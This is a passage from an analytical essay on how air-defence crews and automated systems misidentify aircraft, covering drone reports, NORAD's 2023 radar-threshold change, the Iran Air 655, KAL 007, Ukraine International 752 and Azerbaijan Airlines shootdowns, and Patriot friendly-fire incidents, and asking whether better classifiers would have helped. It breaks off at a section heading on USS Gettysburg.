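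Estimates of size and height do little to show whether the object was a drone or the airliner. The plane, a Dash 8-400, is about 33 metres long, and at 2,800 metres it looks as big as a two-metre object at 175 metres. Witnesses said the object filled most or all of the view through a rifle sight. That counts against the airliner, which would cover only about 0.7 degrees. But an object that filled even a narrow two-degree view at 175 metres would be six metres across, which is very large for a drone. So at least one of these estimates is probably wrong.

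The corrected times make a mistake more plausible than the June evaluation did, but they do not establish that one occurred. The soldiers may have fired at a drone, at the airliner's lights or at something else. The public accounts mention no classifier, and the only automated aid they describe is the flight-tracking service, which apparently identified the airliner correctly. It is unclear from these accounts whether that identification reached the soldiers with rifles and whether they connected it to the right lights. A better classifier would not ensure either.

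### A laser near El Paso

The army denied that the airliner was in any danger at Borris. In Texas, the countermeasure may have been the main danger to civil aircraft. On 11 February 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls US civil airspace, announced a ten-day halt to flights over El Paso and lifted it within hours. Airlines cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures, and some medical flights had to take other routes.

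Officials and unnamed sources gave different reasons for the airspace closure. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the FAA and the Defense Department had halted an incursion by Mexican cartel drones and that "the threat has been neutralized". Two people familiar with the matter told The Texas Tribune that the Pentagon had let the border agency use an anti-drone laser earlier that week. One said that the agency used it near Fort Bliss without coordinating with the FAA, which then closed the airspace to protect civil flights. An administration official said that the agencies had coordinated closely.

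Other press reports said the laser's target was a party balloon. None of the officials quoted in The Texas Tribune mentioned a balloon. The accounts could both be partly true, because cartel drones may have crossed the border in the same week that someone fired a laser at a balloon. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said she had no information about drones on the border.

The drone explanation was plausible because a homeland security official had told Congress that sensors detected more than 27,000 drones within about 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024. That is nearly 150 a day, far more than a Danish army camp is likely to see. But most of these drones carry drugs or watch patrols, so missing one does little harm compared with firing a laser near an airliner.

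No public account establishes whether software or an operator labelled the target, so the case cannot count as a classifier's failure, even if the balloon story is true.

### Lowering the threshold in February 2023

Three years earlier, the United States had changed the settings of its air-defence radars and soon begun shooting at objects it would previously have overlooked. A large Chinese balloon had crossed Alaska, Canada and the continental United States before a fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February 2023. General Glen VanHerck, the commander of NORAD, then admitted that his command had failed to detect earlier Chinese balloons, failures that count as misses in the threshold model.

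VanHerck said NORAD had adjusted some of its velocity gates, the filters that discard slow echoes, to pick up smaller objects. Fighters then shot down an object off northern Alaska on 10 February, another over the Yukon on 11 February and a third over Lake Huron on 12 February. On 16 February President Joe Biden said all three were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. He said there was no evidence of a sudden increase in objects in the sky, and that the military was seeing more of them partly because of the radar changes.

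This comes close to a natural experiment, because operators lowered a detection threshold while the sky stayed much the same, and detections of harmless objects rose. But in the same week, analysts were also scrutinising the radar picture more closely, and leaders had reasons to act sooner after being criticised for letting the first balloon cross the country. The threshold for shooting therefore probably fell too. The two effects can't be separated because NORAD published no count of the extra tracks or of those it examined and let go.

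Three objects are also a very small sample. Even if half of the objects fighters intercepted under the new settings had been threats, there would be a one-in-eight chance of three harmless ones in a row. It is also uncertain what the three objects were. The US military gave up its searches off Alaska and in Lake Huron within a week without finding debris. A balloon club in Illinois had lost contact with a small balloon that, according to wind forecasts, was over the Yukon on the day of the second shootdown, but nobody confirmed that it was the object shot down.

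One apparent false alarm may have been a real object. On 11 February, fighters investigated a radar return over Montana and found nothing. The next day, NORAD linked that return to the object it shot down over Lake Huron. If NORAD was right, a record that listed the Montana return as "nothing found" would wrongly suggest that no object had been there, even though it accurately described the search.

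Calling the shots mistakes understates the case for firing. Officials said the objects were flying at heights where they could endanger airliners, and they believed nobody was aboard. Under the rule for firing, weak evidence of hostility can be enough when a wrongful shot would do little harm. Firing still carried some risk, since the first missile over Lake Huron missed and fell into the water, but hitting a crewed aircraft would have been far worse.

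A velocity gate is a rule that engineers write, but the lesson about thresholds also applies to learned classifiers. A good model might still do better than the gate by keeping slow objects and then separating balloons from the rest.

### How investigators resolved US reports

Weeks before the Chinese balloon became news, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a count of 366 new reports of unidentified objects, mostly from military personnel. It provisionally attributed 163 to balloons or balloon-like objects, 26 to drones or drone-like objects and 6 to clutter such as birds or drifting plastic bags, leaving 171 unexplained.

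The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office, which investigates reports of unidentified objects, received 757 of them between May 2023 and June 2024. In November 2024 it said it had attributed 292 to ordinary objects such as balloons, birds, drones, satellites and aircraft. Another 444 contained too little data to analyse, and 21 merited further study.

| Record | Reports or incidents | Cause found | No cause found |
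|---|---|---|---|
| Trouw, Europe, August to November 2025 | About 60 | 18 (30%) | About 42 (70%) |
| US intelligence count, January 2023 | 366 | 195 (53%), provisional | 171 (47%) |
| Pentagon count, November 2024 | 757 | 292 (39%) | 465 (61%) |

The Pentagon's figures don't show whether any of the 292 explained objects was a threat. The office classifies objects by whether they are anomalous, so it counts a drone as ordinary whether a hobbyist or a foreign intelligence service is flying it. The Chinese balloon would also count as ordinary by this standard.

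The counts also leave out most routine cases. An operator who recognises a flock of geese in two seconds files no report, so investigators see only the cases that somebody found puzzling. Precision in these files could be lower or higher than across all the alerts an operator sees.

More analysis cannot resolve most of the unexplained cases because the necessary data are missing. The Danish evaluation called for equipment that measures the distance to an object and records radar tracks, images and sound by day and night. A measured distance would have been especially useful at Borris, because it distinguishes a drone at 175 metres from an airliner at 2,800 metres even when both look the same size.

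## Investigations of airliners shot down by mistake

It remains uncertain whether soldiers at Borris fired at an airliner. In four other cases since 1983, a military unit definitely hit an airliner, and 773 people died in all. Investigators have reconstructed three of the four in enough detail to identify each mistake and the people who could have caught it. No public account of the four mentions a machine-learning classifier.

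### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the radar data and most of the operators' button presses. In the US military's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, Fogarty (1988) compared these recordings with the crew's testimony. The recordings do not cover the consoles of the captain and his two senior advisers.

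The crew had reasons to expect an attack. *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats and had entered Iranian waters. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another US warship, the *Stark*, and killed 37 sailors. Commanders then stressed that crews need not wait to be shot at. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July weekend. Iran had also just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the air force.

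The ship's displays gave range in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each) and altitude in feet (1,000 feet is about 300 metres).

| Time (UTC) | Recorded range and altitude | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet | Detected the aircraft and labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Sent the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a military IFF code and an F-14 |
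| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters that the ship would fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Held fire and gave the order to point a fire-control radar at the aircraft |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards began reporting a descent |
| 06:54:05 | Under 12 miles, about 12,400 feet | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Launched two missiles |
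| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

Flight 655 was first labelled an assumed enemy under a standing order that applied to every track from Iran. The identification supervisor looked for the flight in an airline timetable but did not find a match; it had left 27 minutes late. He then queried the aircraft with an IFF unit whose listening window an operator must move by hand to follow a track. He left the window over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship.

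The unit showed a military reply, code 1100, only in the first minutes of the flight. The ship's intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The main Aegis system never linked the reply to the track and recorded only the civilian code 6760, which the airliner transmitted from take-off until the missile hit.

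The supervisor announced a possible F-14 to the whole control room, and another operator typed "F-14" beside the symbol on the large screen. The tag did not show that the identification was based on a single reply. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed the air picture to senior officers, queried the aircraft again and received only a civilian code, but he remained convinced that it was a fighter.

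#### A climb reported as a descent

The captain received correct range and altitude reports until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The coordinator then began reporting over the internal voice circuit that it was descending, although his own console showed a steady climb. Three other crew members agreed with him, perhaps because they had heard his reports. The coordinator testified that he gave reports at 11, possibly 10, and 9 miles, numbers that could be mistaken for altitudes in thousands of feet. Fogarty considered it entirely possible that the coordinator read out only ranges, which others took for altitudes, or that he confused the two numbers on his display.

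A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, whom Fogarty consulted after the hearings, suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure an attack is under way unconsciously distort new data to fit that belief. This is plausible but hard to test afterwards, because a simple misreading would have led people to say the same things.

Some of the testimony also described the wrong moment. Several operators remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed a second time 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

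The ship's written report that day gave the airliner's speed as 445 knots, but it had been flying at about 385. One possible source of the error is a reused track number. *Vincennes* first labeled the airliner track 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*. Three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. An operator on *Vincennes* selected that track for five seconds, when the aircraft was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The similar speeds may be a coincidence. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but someone could still have looked up 4474.

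#### Warnings without an answer

Fogarty counted nine warnings to the aircraft. Five went out on a military distress frequency that the airliner could not receive. The task force had briefed arriving ships that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on that frequency, so silence there was about as likely from an airliner as from a fighter.

Silence on the civilian frequency meant somewhat more, but the pilots may not have realised that the calls were for them. *Vincennes* addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft by its course and ground speed, which differs from the airspeed shown on a pilot's instruments. Only the last warning, which *Sides* sent less than a minute before the captain of *Vincennes* turned the firing key, appears to have included the transponder code.

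Most of the captain's other evidence was also weak. The airliner was 3 to 4 miles from the centre of its air corridor, but still inside it, because the corridor was 20 miles wide. Its speed was consistent with both a climbing Airbus and a patrolling F-14. The reported military code and descent would have distinguished a fighter from an airliner much better, but both reports were wrong.

The base rate of military aircraft depended on which earlier flights the crew used for comparison. Airliners were scheduled to leave Bandar Abbas at six times that Sunday, while F-14s had flown one patrol a day in the previous week. But Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield to join a naval battle in April. Of the 150 challenges that US ships had issued in the month before the shootdown, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only 2 to commercial ones. A crew used to that mix could easily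 assume that any aircraft it had to challenge was military.

#### Who could have stopped the shot

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn to aim the other threw books and equipment off the desks. At 06:51 an officer called out that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had said he would fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles, but he let it pass that point because the ship had detected no fighter radar.

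Rogers's principal adviser on air threats was better placed to catch the altitude error. He could have seen on his console that the aircraft was climbing, but he had only 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and the decision. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer into the adviser's seat, so the job of checking the air picture fell to a less experienced replacement.

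Headquarters had about three minutes to respond. It agreed to the engagement and told *Vincennes* to warn the aircraft first, but it had no time to verify that the aircraft was an F-14 and relied on the ship's report. A second approval adds little protection when it depends on the first unit's identification.

On *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two crew members judged that the aircraft was an Iranian airliner. They said they had reported this, but the officer they named did not remember hearing it. Their captain decided that the aircraft was no threat, partly because of how far from his ship it would pass and partly because F-14s could do little against ships. He did not need to identify the aircraft to reach this judgement, which was easier for him because it was not heading for his ship.

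Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. He also argued that without the F-14 label, the crew would still have treated the aircraft as an assumed enemy and would probably have acted the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Crowe as saying that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had *not* come to join the battle.

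If Crowe is right, the standing order to assume hostility mattered more than either mistake. But Rogers had held fire at 20 miles because one expected sign of a fighter was missing. This suggests a correct altitude, or doubt about the military code, might also have made him wait.

#### Why this was not simple over-trust in a machine

Aegis tracked the airliner accurately and showed its correct code and altitude. Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied on the system alone, he might not have fired. Aegis did not label the aircraft an F-14, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. Crew members trusted each other's spoken reports over the numbers on their own consoles, which is nearly the reverse of automation bias. It is not quite algorithm aversion either, because most of them did not look at the altitude Aegis displayed, let alone consider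 and reject it.

The equipment's design still contributed. The IFF window did not move with the track. The large screen could not show altitude, so checking it meant reading a small display, which Rogers habitually left to others. The large screen did show the typed "F-14" tag, which looked the same as a correct identification. Crowe recommended displaying whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, a modest change that directly addresses the error.

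### Korean Air Lines 007

Soviet air defence had more than two hours to identify Korean Air Lines Flight 007, compared with minutes for the crew of *Vincennes*. A Soviet fighter shot down the Boeing 747, which was flying from Anchorage to Seoul, near Sakhalin on 1 September 1983 local time, killing all 269 people on board. After Russia released the flight recorders, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, reopened its investigation and published a second report in 1993.

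The airliner had drifted hundreds of kilometres off course because its autopilot was holding a constant compass heading instead of following the programmed route, and the pilots did not notice. A US RC-135 reconnaissance plane had been flying off the Kamchatka peninsula that night. When the airliner unexpectedly appeared on radar from the same area, Soviet controllers took it for an RC-135. Fighters failed to catch the airliner over Kamchatka, and it flew on across the Sea of Okhotsk towards Sakhalin.

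Over Sakhalin, there were growing signs that the aircraft was not a spy plane. Gennadi Osipovich, the pilot of the Su-15 fighter that intercepted the airliner, reported that its navigation lights were on and its beacon was flashing, which would be odd for an intruder trying to hide. A senior general asked whether it might be a civilian aircraft. The general commanding the fighters on Sakhalin dismissed the idea because the aircraft had already flown over Kamchatka without identifying itself.

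Other signs seemed to support the belief but had innocent explanations. The aircraft did not answer the fighter's IFF query because a Western airliner's transponder could not reply to a Soviet military code. When it slowed down, it looked as if it was evading the fighter, but it was slowing because Tokyo had just cleared it to climb. Osipovich fired bursts from his cannon as a warning, but without tracer rounds the airliner's crew probably could not see them. Nobody called the airliner on the international distress frequency. ICAO concluded that Soviet commanders had assumed it was an intelligence aircraft and had not made every effort to identify it.

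The long warning helped less than it might have because the final decision was still hurried. Sakhalin is narrow, and the aircraft was about to leave Soviet airspace for the second time that night. The generals could have ordered the fighter to fly alongside for a closer look, but the intruder might have escaped.

Osipovich told The New York Times in 1996 that he had seen two rows of windows and knew the aircraft was a civilian type. He said this meant little to him because a military could convert such a plane for its own use. He did not tell the ground controllers, and they did not ask. He gave this account 13 years after the shootdown, so it is weaker evidence than the recorded radio traffic. If it is accurate, the person with the best information about the aircraft's type thought the type was irrelevant to the aircraft's purpose.

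### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at a Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier Iran had launched missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops. Its forces were expecting retaliation, but airliners were still using Tehran's main airport.

According to the 2021 final report of Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, the crew of a mobile missile launcher failed to realign its radar after moving the launcher, so the radar's bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was south-east of the unit, climbing away from the airport, but on the operator's screen it appeared to be coming from the south-west, where no departing airliner should have been.

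The operator reported the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The unit's procedures forbade firing without an answer, but the operator fired less than a minute after detecting the aircraft and launched a second missile about half a minute later. An Iranian commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said three days after the shootdown that the operator mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

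The data were therefore wrong before anyone interpreted them, whereas the altitude data on *Vincennes* were correct. The misalignment cannot fully explain the mistake, though, because it changed the aircraft's apparent position but not its apparent size or rate of climb. The crew members who moved the launcher, the operator, and the officials who kept the airport open could each have prevented the shot. The coordination centre could not, because it never received the report.

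A Canadian government forensic team, which had no access to the unit or its crew, concluded in 2021 that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. It found no evidence of premeditation but criticised Iran for giving too little evidence to support its account. The details of the misalignment and the failed message therefore come almost entirely from Iran.

### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

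Even less is public about the most recent of the four cases. On 25 December 2024, an Embraer 190 was approaching Grozny, in the Russian republic of Chechnya, during Ukrainian air strikes on the region. OSW (2024), a Polish research institute, cites reports that someone was jamming the plane's GPS signal. According to Orda's *AZAL Plane Crash*, the cockpit recorder picked up the sound of an impact at 05:13:31, the cabin began to lose pressure eight seconds later, and a second impact followed within the same minute. The pilots diverted across the Caspian Sea, and the plane crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people on board, 38 died (The Moscow Times, *Azerbaijan and Russia to Restore Direct Flights Halted After Deadly Plane Crash*, 2026).

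Three days after the crash, President Vladimir Putin apologised and admitted that Russian air defences had been active, but did not accept responsibility (Fortune's *Putin apologizes to Azerbaijan and admits Russian air defense was working* (2024)). Russia conceded more in a settlement with Azerbaijan. Their joint statement attributes the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system" in Russian airspace (Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026)).

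That phrase could describe an accidental launch, an automatic engagement that nobody stopped, or a deliberate shot at the wrong target, and each would call for a different remedy. Kazakhstan's interim report does not settle the question. According to The Astana Times' *AZAL Crash Near Aktau*, it found that warhead fragments had probably caused the damage but did not establish their origin. *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings*, from the Azerbaijani outlet Report.az, names a Russian Pantsir-S system. Caucasian Knot reported that Kazakh investigators were still working after the settlement. Until someone publishes what the air-defence crew saw and did, the case shows only that an airliner was flying through airspace where air defences were firing.

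### Would a better classifier have helped?

| Case | Automation present | Main error | Expectation of attack | Civil airspace | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Aegis tracking, IFF, rule-based labels | Misread data and one IFF reply assigned to the wrong aircraft | Gun battle and intelligence warnings | Open | About 4 minutes for the captain |
| Korean Air Lines 007 | Radar, IFF | Contrary signs dismissed | Belief that it was a spy plane | Airliner far outside its route | More than 2 hours, but minutes over Sakhalin |
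| Ukraine International 752 | Mobile missile system with its own radar | Wrong direction in the data | Retaliation after a missile strike | Open | Less than 1 minute |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | Unknown | Unknown | Ukrainian strikes under way | In use by the airliner | Unknown |

The strongest case for a classifier is Ukraine International 752. A Boeing 737 reflects far more radar energy than a cruise missile, and it climbs after take-off instead of flying low. A classifier that used these features could have contradicted the operator's impression even though the radar was misaligned. It would also have worked within the unit, without needing the link to command, which had failed. However, a classifier that used the direction of approach would have repeated the radar's error. The operator had also already ignored a rule against firing without approval, and might have ignored a label as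 well. A cheap receiver for airliners' transponder signals could also have helped reveal the misalignment, because it would have shown an airliner where the radar showed nothing.

Radar operators on *Vincennes* had no way to judge the size of Iran Air 655. Software that recognised an airliner from its engines could have replaced the F-14 tag with a correct one on the screen everyone was watching. The new tag might have prompted the adviser to check the altitude.

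It is less clear whether an "airliner" label would have justified holding fire. Suppose Rogers was 90 per cent sure the aircraft was hostile, and a classifier that labels 98 per cent of airliners and 2 per cent of fighters as "airliner" gave this track that label. The odds that the aircraft was hostile would fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 49, a probability of about 16 per cent. A captain who considered failing to fire on a hostile aircraft ten times as bad as shooting down an airliner should still fire, because that weighting sets the threshold for firing at about 9 per cent. If Rogers had begun at 80 per cent, the same label would have lowered the probability to below 8 per cent, and by the same weighting he should have held fire.

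Even that calculation overstates the classifier's value, because it assumes that only a fighter could be hostile. The task force's orders described the most serious threat as a suicide attack by an aircraft that seemed to be operating normally, so a captain who took them literally could not treat "airliner" as proof of safety. The crew also did not use correct data that a machine had already given them.

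A type label would probably have helped least with Korean Air Lines 007. If the later account by Osipovich, the Soviet pilot, is true, he recognised a civilian type and fired anyway. He did not report this, whereas software would have sent "Boeing 747" straight to the generals, one of whom was already asking whether the aircraft was civilian. They might have hesitated. But the general who ordered the attack gave the intrusion itself as his reason, and a correct type label would not have changed the fact that the aircraft had intruded.

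### Hindsight, self-protection and missing near misses

Investigators already know that the target was an airliner, so the correct transponder code and the climb stand out in the recordings. The crew of *Vincennes* had to notice them while dealing with gunboats, an Iranian patrol plane and several people talking on one circuit. Hindsight can also make a vague error seem precise. A reader of a nine-row timeline may forget that nobody in the control room had one.

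States also have an interest in what investigations find. The US military investigated its own ship, and Crowe, who reviewed the findings, had given the public an inaccurate first account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had overstated the airliner's speed and wrongly said it was diving and outside its air corridor. Time reported that navy leaders had feared for weeks that the inquiry would damage Aegis's reputation. This is a reason to be cautious about Fogarty's praise of the system, although data from *Sides* independently confirmed that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Other governments withheld more information. Soviet authorities concealed the Korean airliner's flight recorders for years, and Iran denied for three days that it had shot down the Ukrainian airliner.

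Records of near misses would show how often crews face the same signs and hold fire, but militaries seldom publish them. Fogarty mentions one near miss that involved no missile. On 8 June 1988 the frigate USS *Halyburton* repeatedly challenged an aircraft that was landing at Dubai. A British Airways flight answered, turned as the ship directed and almost collided with another airliner. The incident became public because Dubai's air traffic controllers protested. If a crew almost fired on an aircraft and then recognised it as an airliner, people outside the ship might never find out.

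## Investigations of friendly fire and of undetected attacks

When a unit shoots down an aircraft from its own side, investigators can usually examine the records of both the unit and the aircraft, which they seldom could after the airliner shootdowns. The public case closest to a classifier error is a friendly fire incident from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which the computer of a US Patriot missile battery labelled a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and the crew shot it down. The software applied criteria that people had written rather than a model learned from data, but it did the same task as a classifier, assigning a track to a category.

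### A Tornado labelled as a missile

Patriot consists of a radar, missile launchers and a van from which two people control an engagement. In Iraq its task was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. Its crews could still defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

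At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend, at about 5,500 metres. According to the Royal Air Force's inquiry, summarised in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and launched a missile, which killed both airmen. FlightGlobal put the Tornado about 25 kilometres away.

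The software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Like a low threshold, broad criteria catch more kinds of missile but also more aircraft. They may suit a battery that could be sent anywhere, but this one was near an air base where friendly jets descended to land. A learned classifier could fail similarly if its developers trained it on every known missile but few friendly aircraft coming in to land.

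One of the software's criteria was the lack of an IFF reply. A crew that saw the missile symbol, queried the track and took the lack of a reply as confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice. It is unclear from the public summary whether this crew did so, but the symbol carried no warning against it.

The Tornado did not answer IFF queries because its IFF set had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the set before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The missile battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry listed the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a set with no power could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

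#### What mode, and how long?

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

It is unclear from public accounts which mode the battery was in. Hawley attributes both of Patriot's shootdowns in 2003 to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile, which fits semi-automatic mode better. The mode may have made little practical difference, because the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

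According to the ministry's inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, gives less than ten seconds. Neither source explains the difference, though Hawley may have been counting only the last part of the engagement. The inquiry's figure is probably better because it had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed the track was a missile aimed at them, and waiting would have been dangerous if they had been right.

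Accounts of the case also describe the battery as "autonomous", meaning that it had no direct link to battalion headquarters because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The term does not refer to a third engagement mode. The crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture. The inquiry thought that with this picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set.

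Jovchevski and colleagues classed the Patriot shootdowns as automation bias, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had little evidence to contradict the system's classification of the aircraft. They could have waited for better evidence, but their training discouraged it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the existing rules.

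### The second Patriot shootdown

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered the launchers put on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to ready. This safeguard failed in April 2003, when a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

In Hawley's 2017 account, the system reported a false ballistic missile track, which specialists later attributed to radar interference. The launchers were on standby, which gave people a chance to intervene. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries under the command post were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know which mode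 they were in or forgot under pressure.

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded instead that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley doubts that the operators knew they had engaged an aircraft. In Hawley's account, the interceptor turned on its own seeker near the target, searched for a missile that was not there and found the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

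The two versions call for different remedies. If the system mislabelled a real aircraft, a better classifier might have corrected the error. If there was no object behind the track, the fault lay earlier, in the software that forms tracks. The agreement of two batteries and a command centre would also have been much weaker evidence than it seemed if all three relied on returns that the same interference had corrupted.

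An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley called this hindsight bias, because the crews in both cases had done what the Army had trained them to do. The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, then barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The batteries launched no more missiles in that war. No further ballistic missiles came, so it is unknown how the restriction would have affected the defence against them.

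In a third incident, about 50 kilometres south of Najaf, a Patriot radar illuminated a US F-16. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. No soldiers were hurt. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon official, said the pilot may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one. Patriot batteries therefore faced at least one real anti-radiation missile in 2003, fired by a US aircraft.

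### Two mistakes in eleven shots

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, a friendly-fire rate of 18 per cent. The rate is far lower when measured against the number of friendly flights. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units, and estimated that the units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft.

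If every unit had observed every flight once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, with less than one mistaken shot per million. The true number of observations is unknown, and no public source reports how many wrong labels crews ignored. Still, the board counted more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so the base-rate problem does appear in combat data.

The board identified three shortcomings. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems did not share and match their tracks as planners assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator oversight and control. Government Executive's *Army describes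 Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing went further and urged crews to run the system manually.

Hawley's explanation begins with Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are few friendly or civilian objects to confuse with a warhead. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, but Patriot works much lower, where confusion is far more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using automatic mode. The guidance changed after the mode seemed to work well in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control each step.

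The Army then reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews. Operational tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully correct the problem and the Army did not teach operators about it. Training consisted largely of what an Army board called "rote drills", and units put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley warned against reliance on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so he is well informed but also has a stake in the explanation. The Defense Science Board, however, reached similar conclusions about trust and control.

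Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people monitor automated systems poorly, and that those who have stopped controlling something by hand are slow to take over when it fails. He considers an automated system with a badly trained crew to be fully automated in practice, whatever the rules require of the person at the console.

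Hawley therefore agrees with the board that people should control firing decisions, but doubts that giving them more authority is enough. He wants crews to practise on difficult and ambiguous cases and to expect the software to be wrong sometimes. He also accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who insist on approving each step. When the Army tested revised software a few years after the war, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent. The operators in that test had not reached their training goals, so the results can't separate the effect of the new software from that of poor preparation.

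### Identification by eye

People can make the same kind of mistake without a label from a machine. On 14 April 1994, nine years before the Tornado's loss, two US Air Force F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had flown past the helicopters and identified them by eye as Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-designed type. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks, which made their outline more like a Hind's.

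IFF queries did not correct the mistake. The second pilot could not positively identify the helicopters but did not tell the leader, who therefore had no reason to doubt his own identification. The crew of a radar plane had been in contact with the Black Hawks earlier but did not warn the fighters. The error passed from one person to the next, much as a wrong label passes from a computer to a crew. Relying on a person to identify targets by sight instead of on Patriot's software would have removed one source of error but introduced another.

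### USS *Gettysburg*

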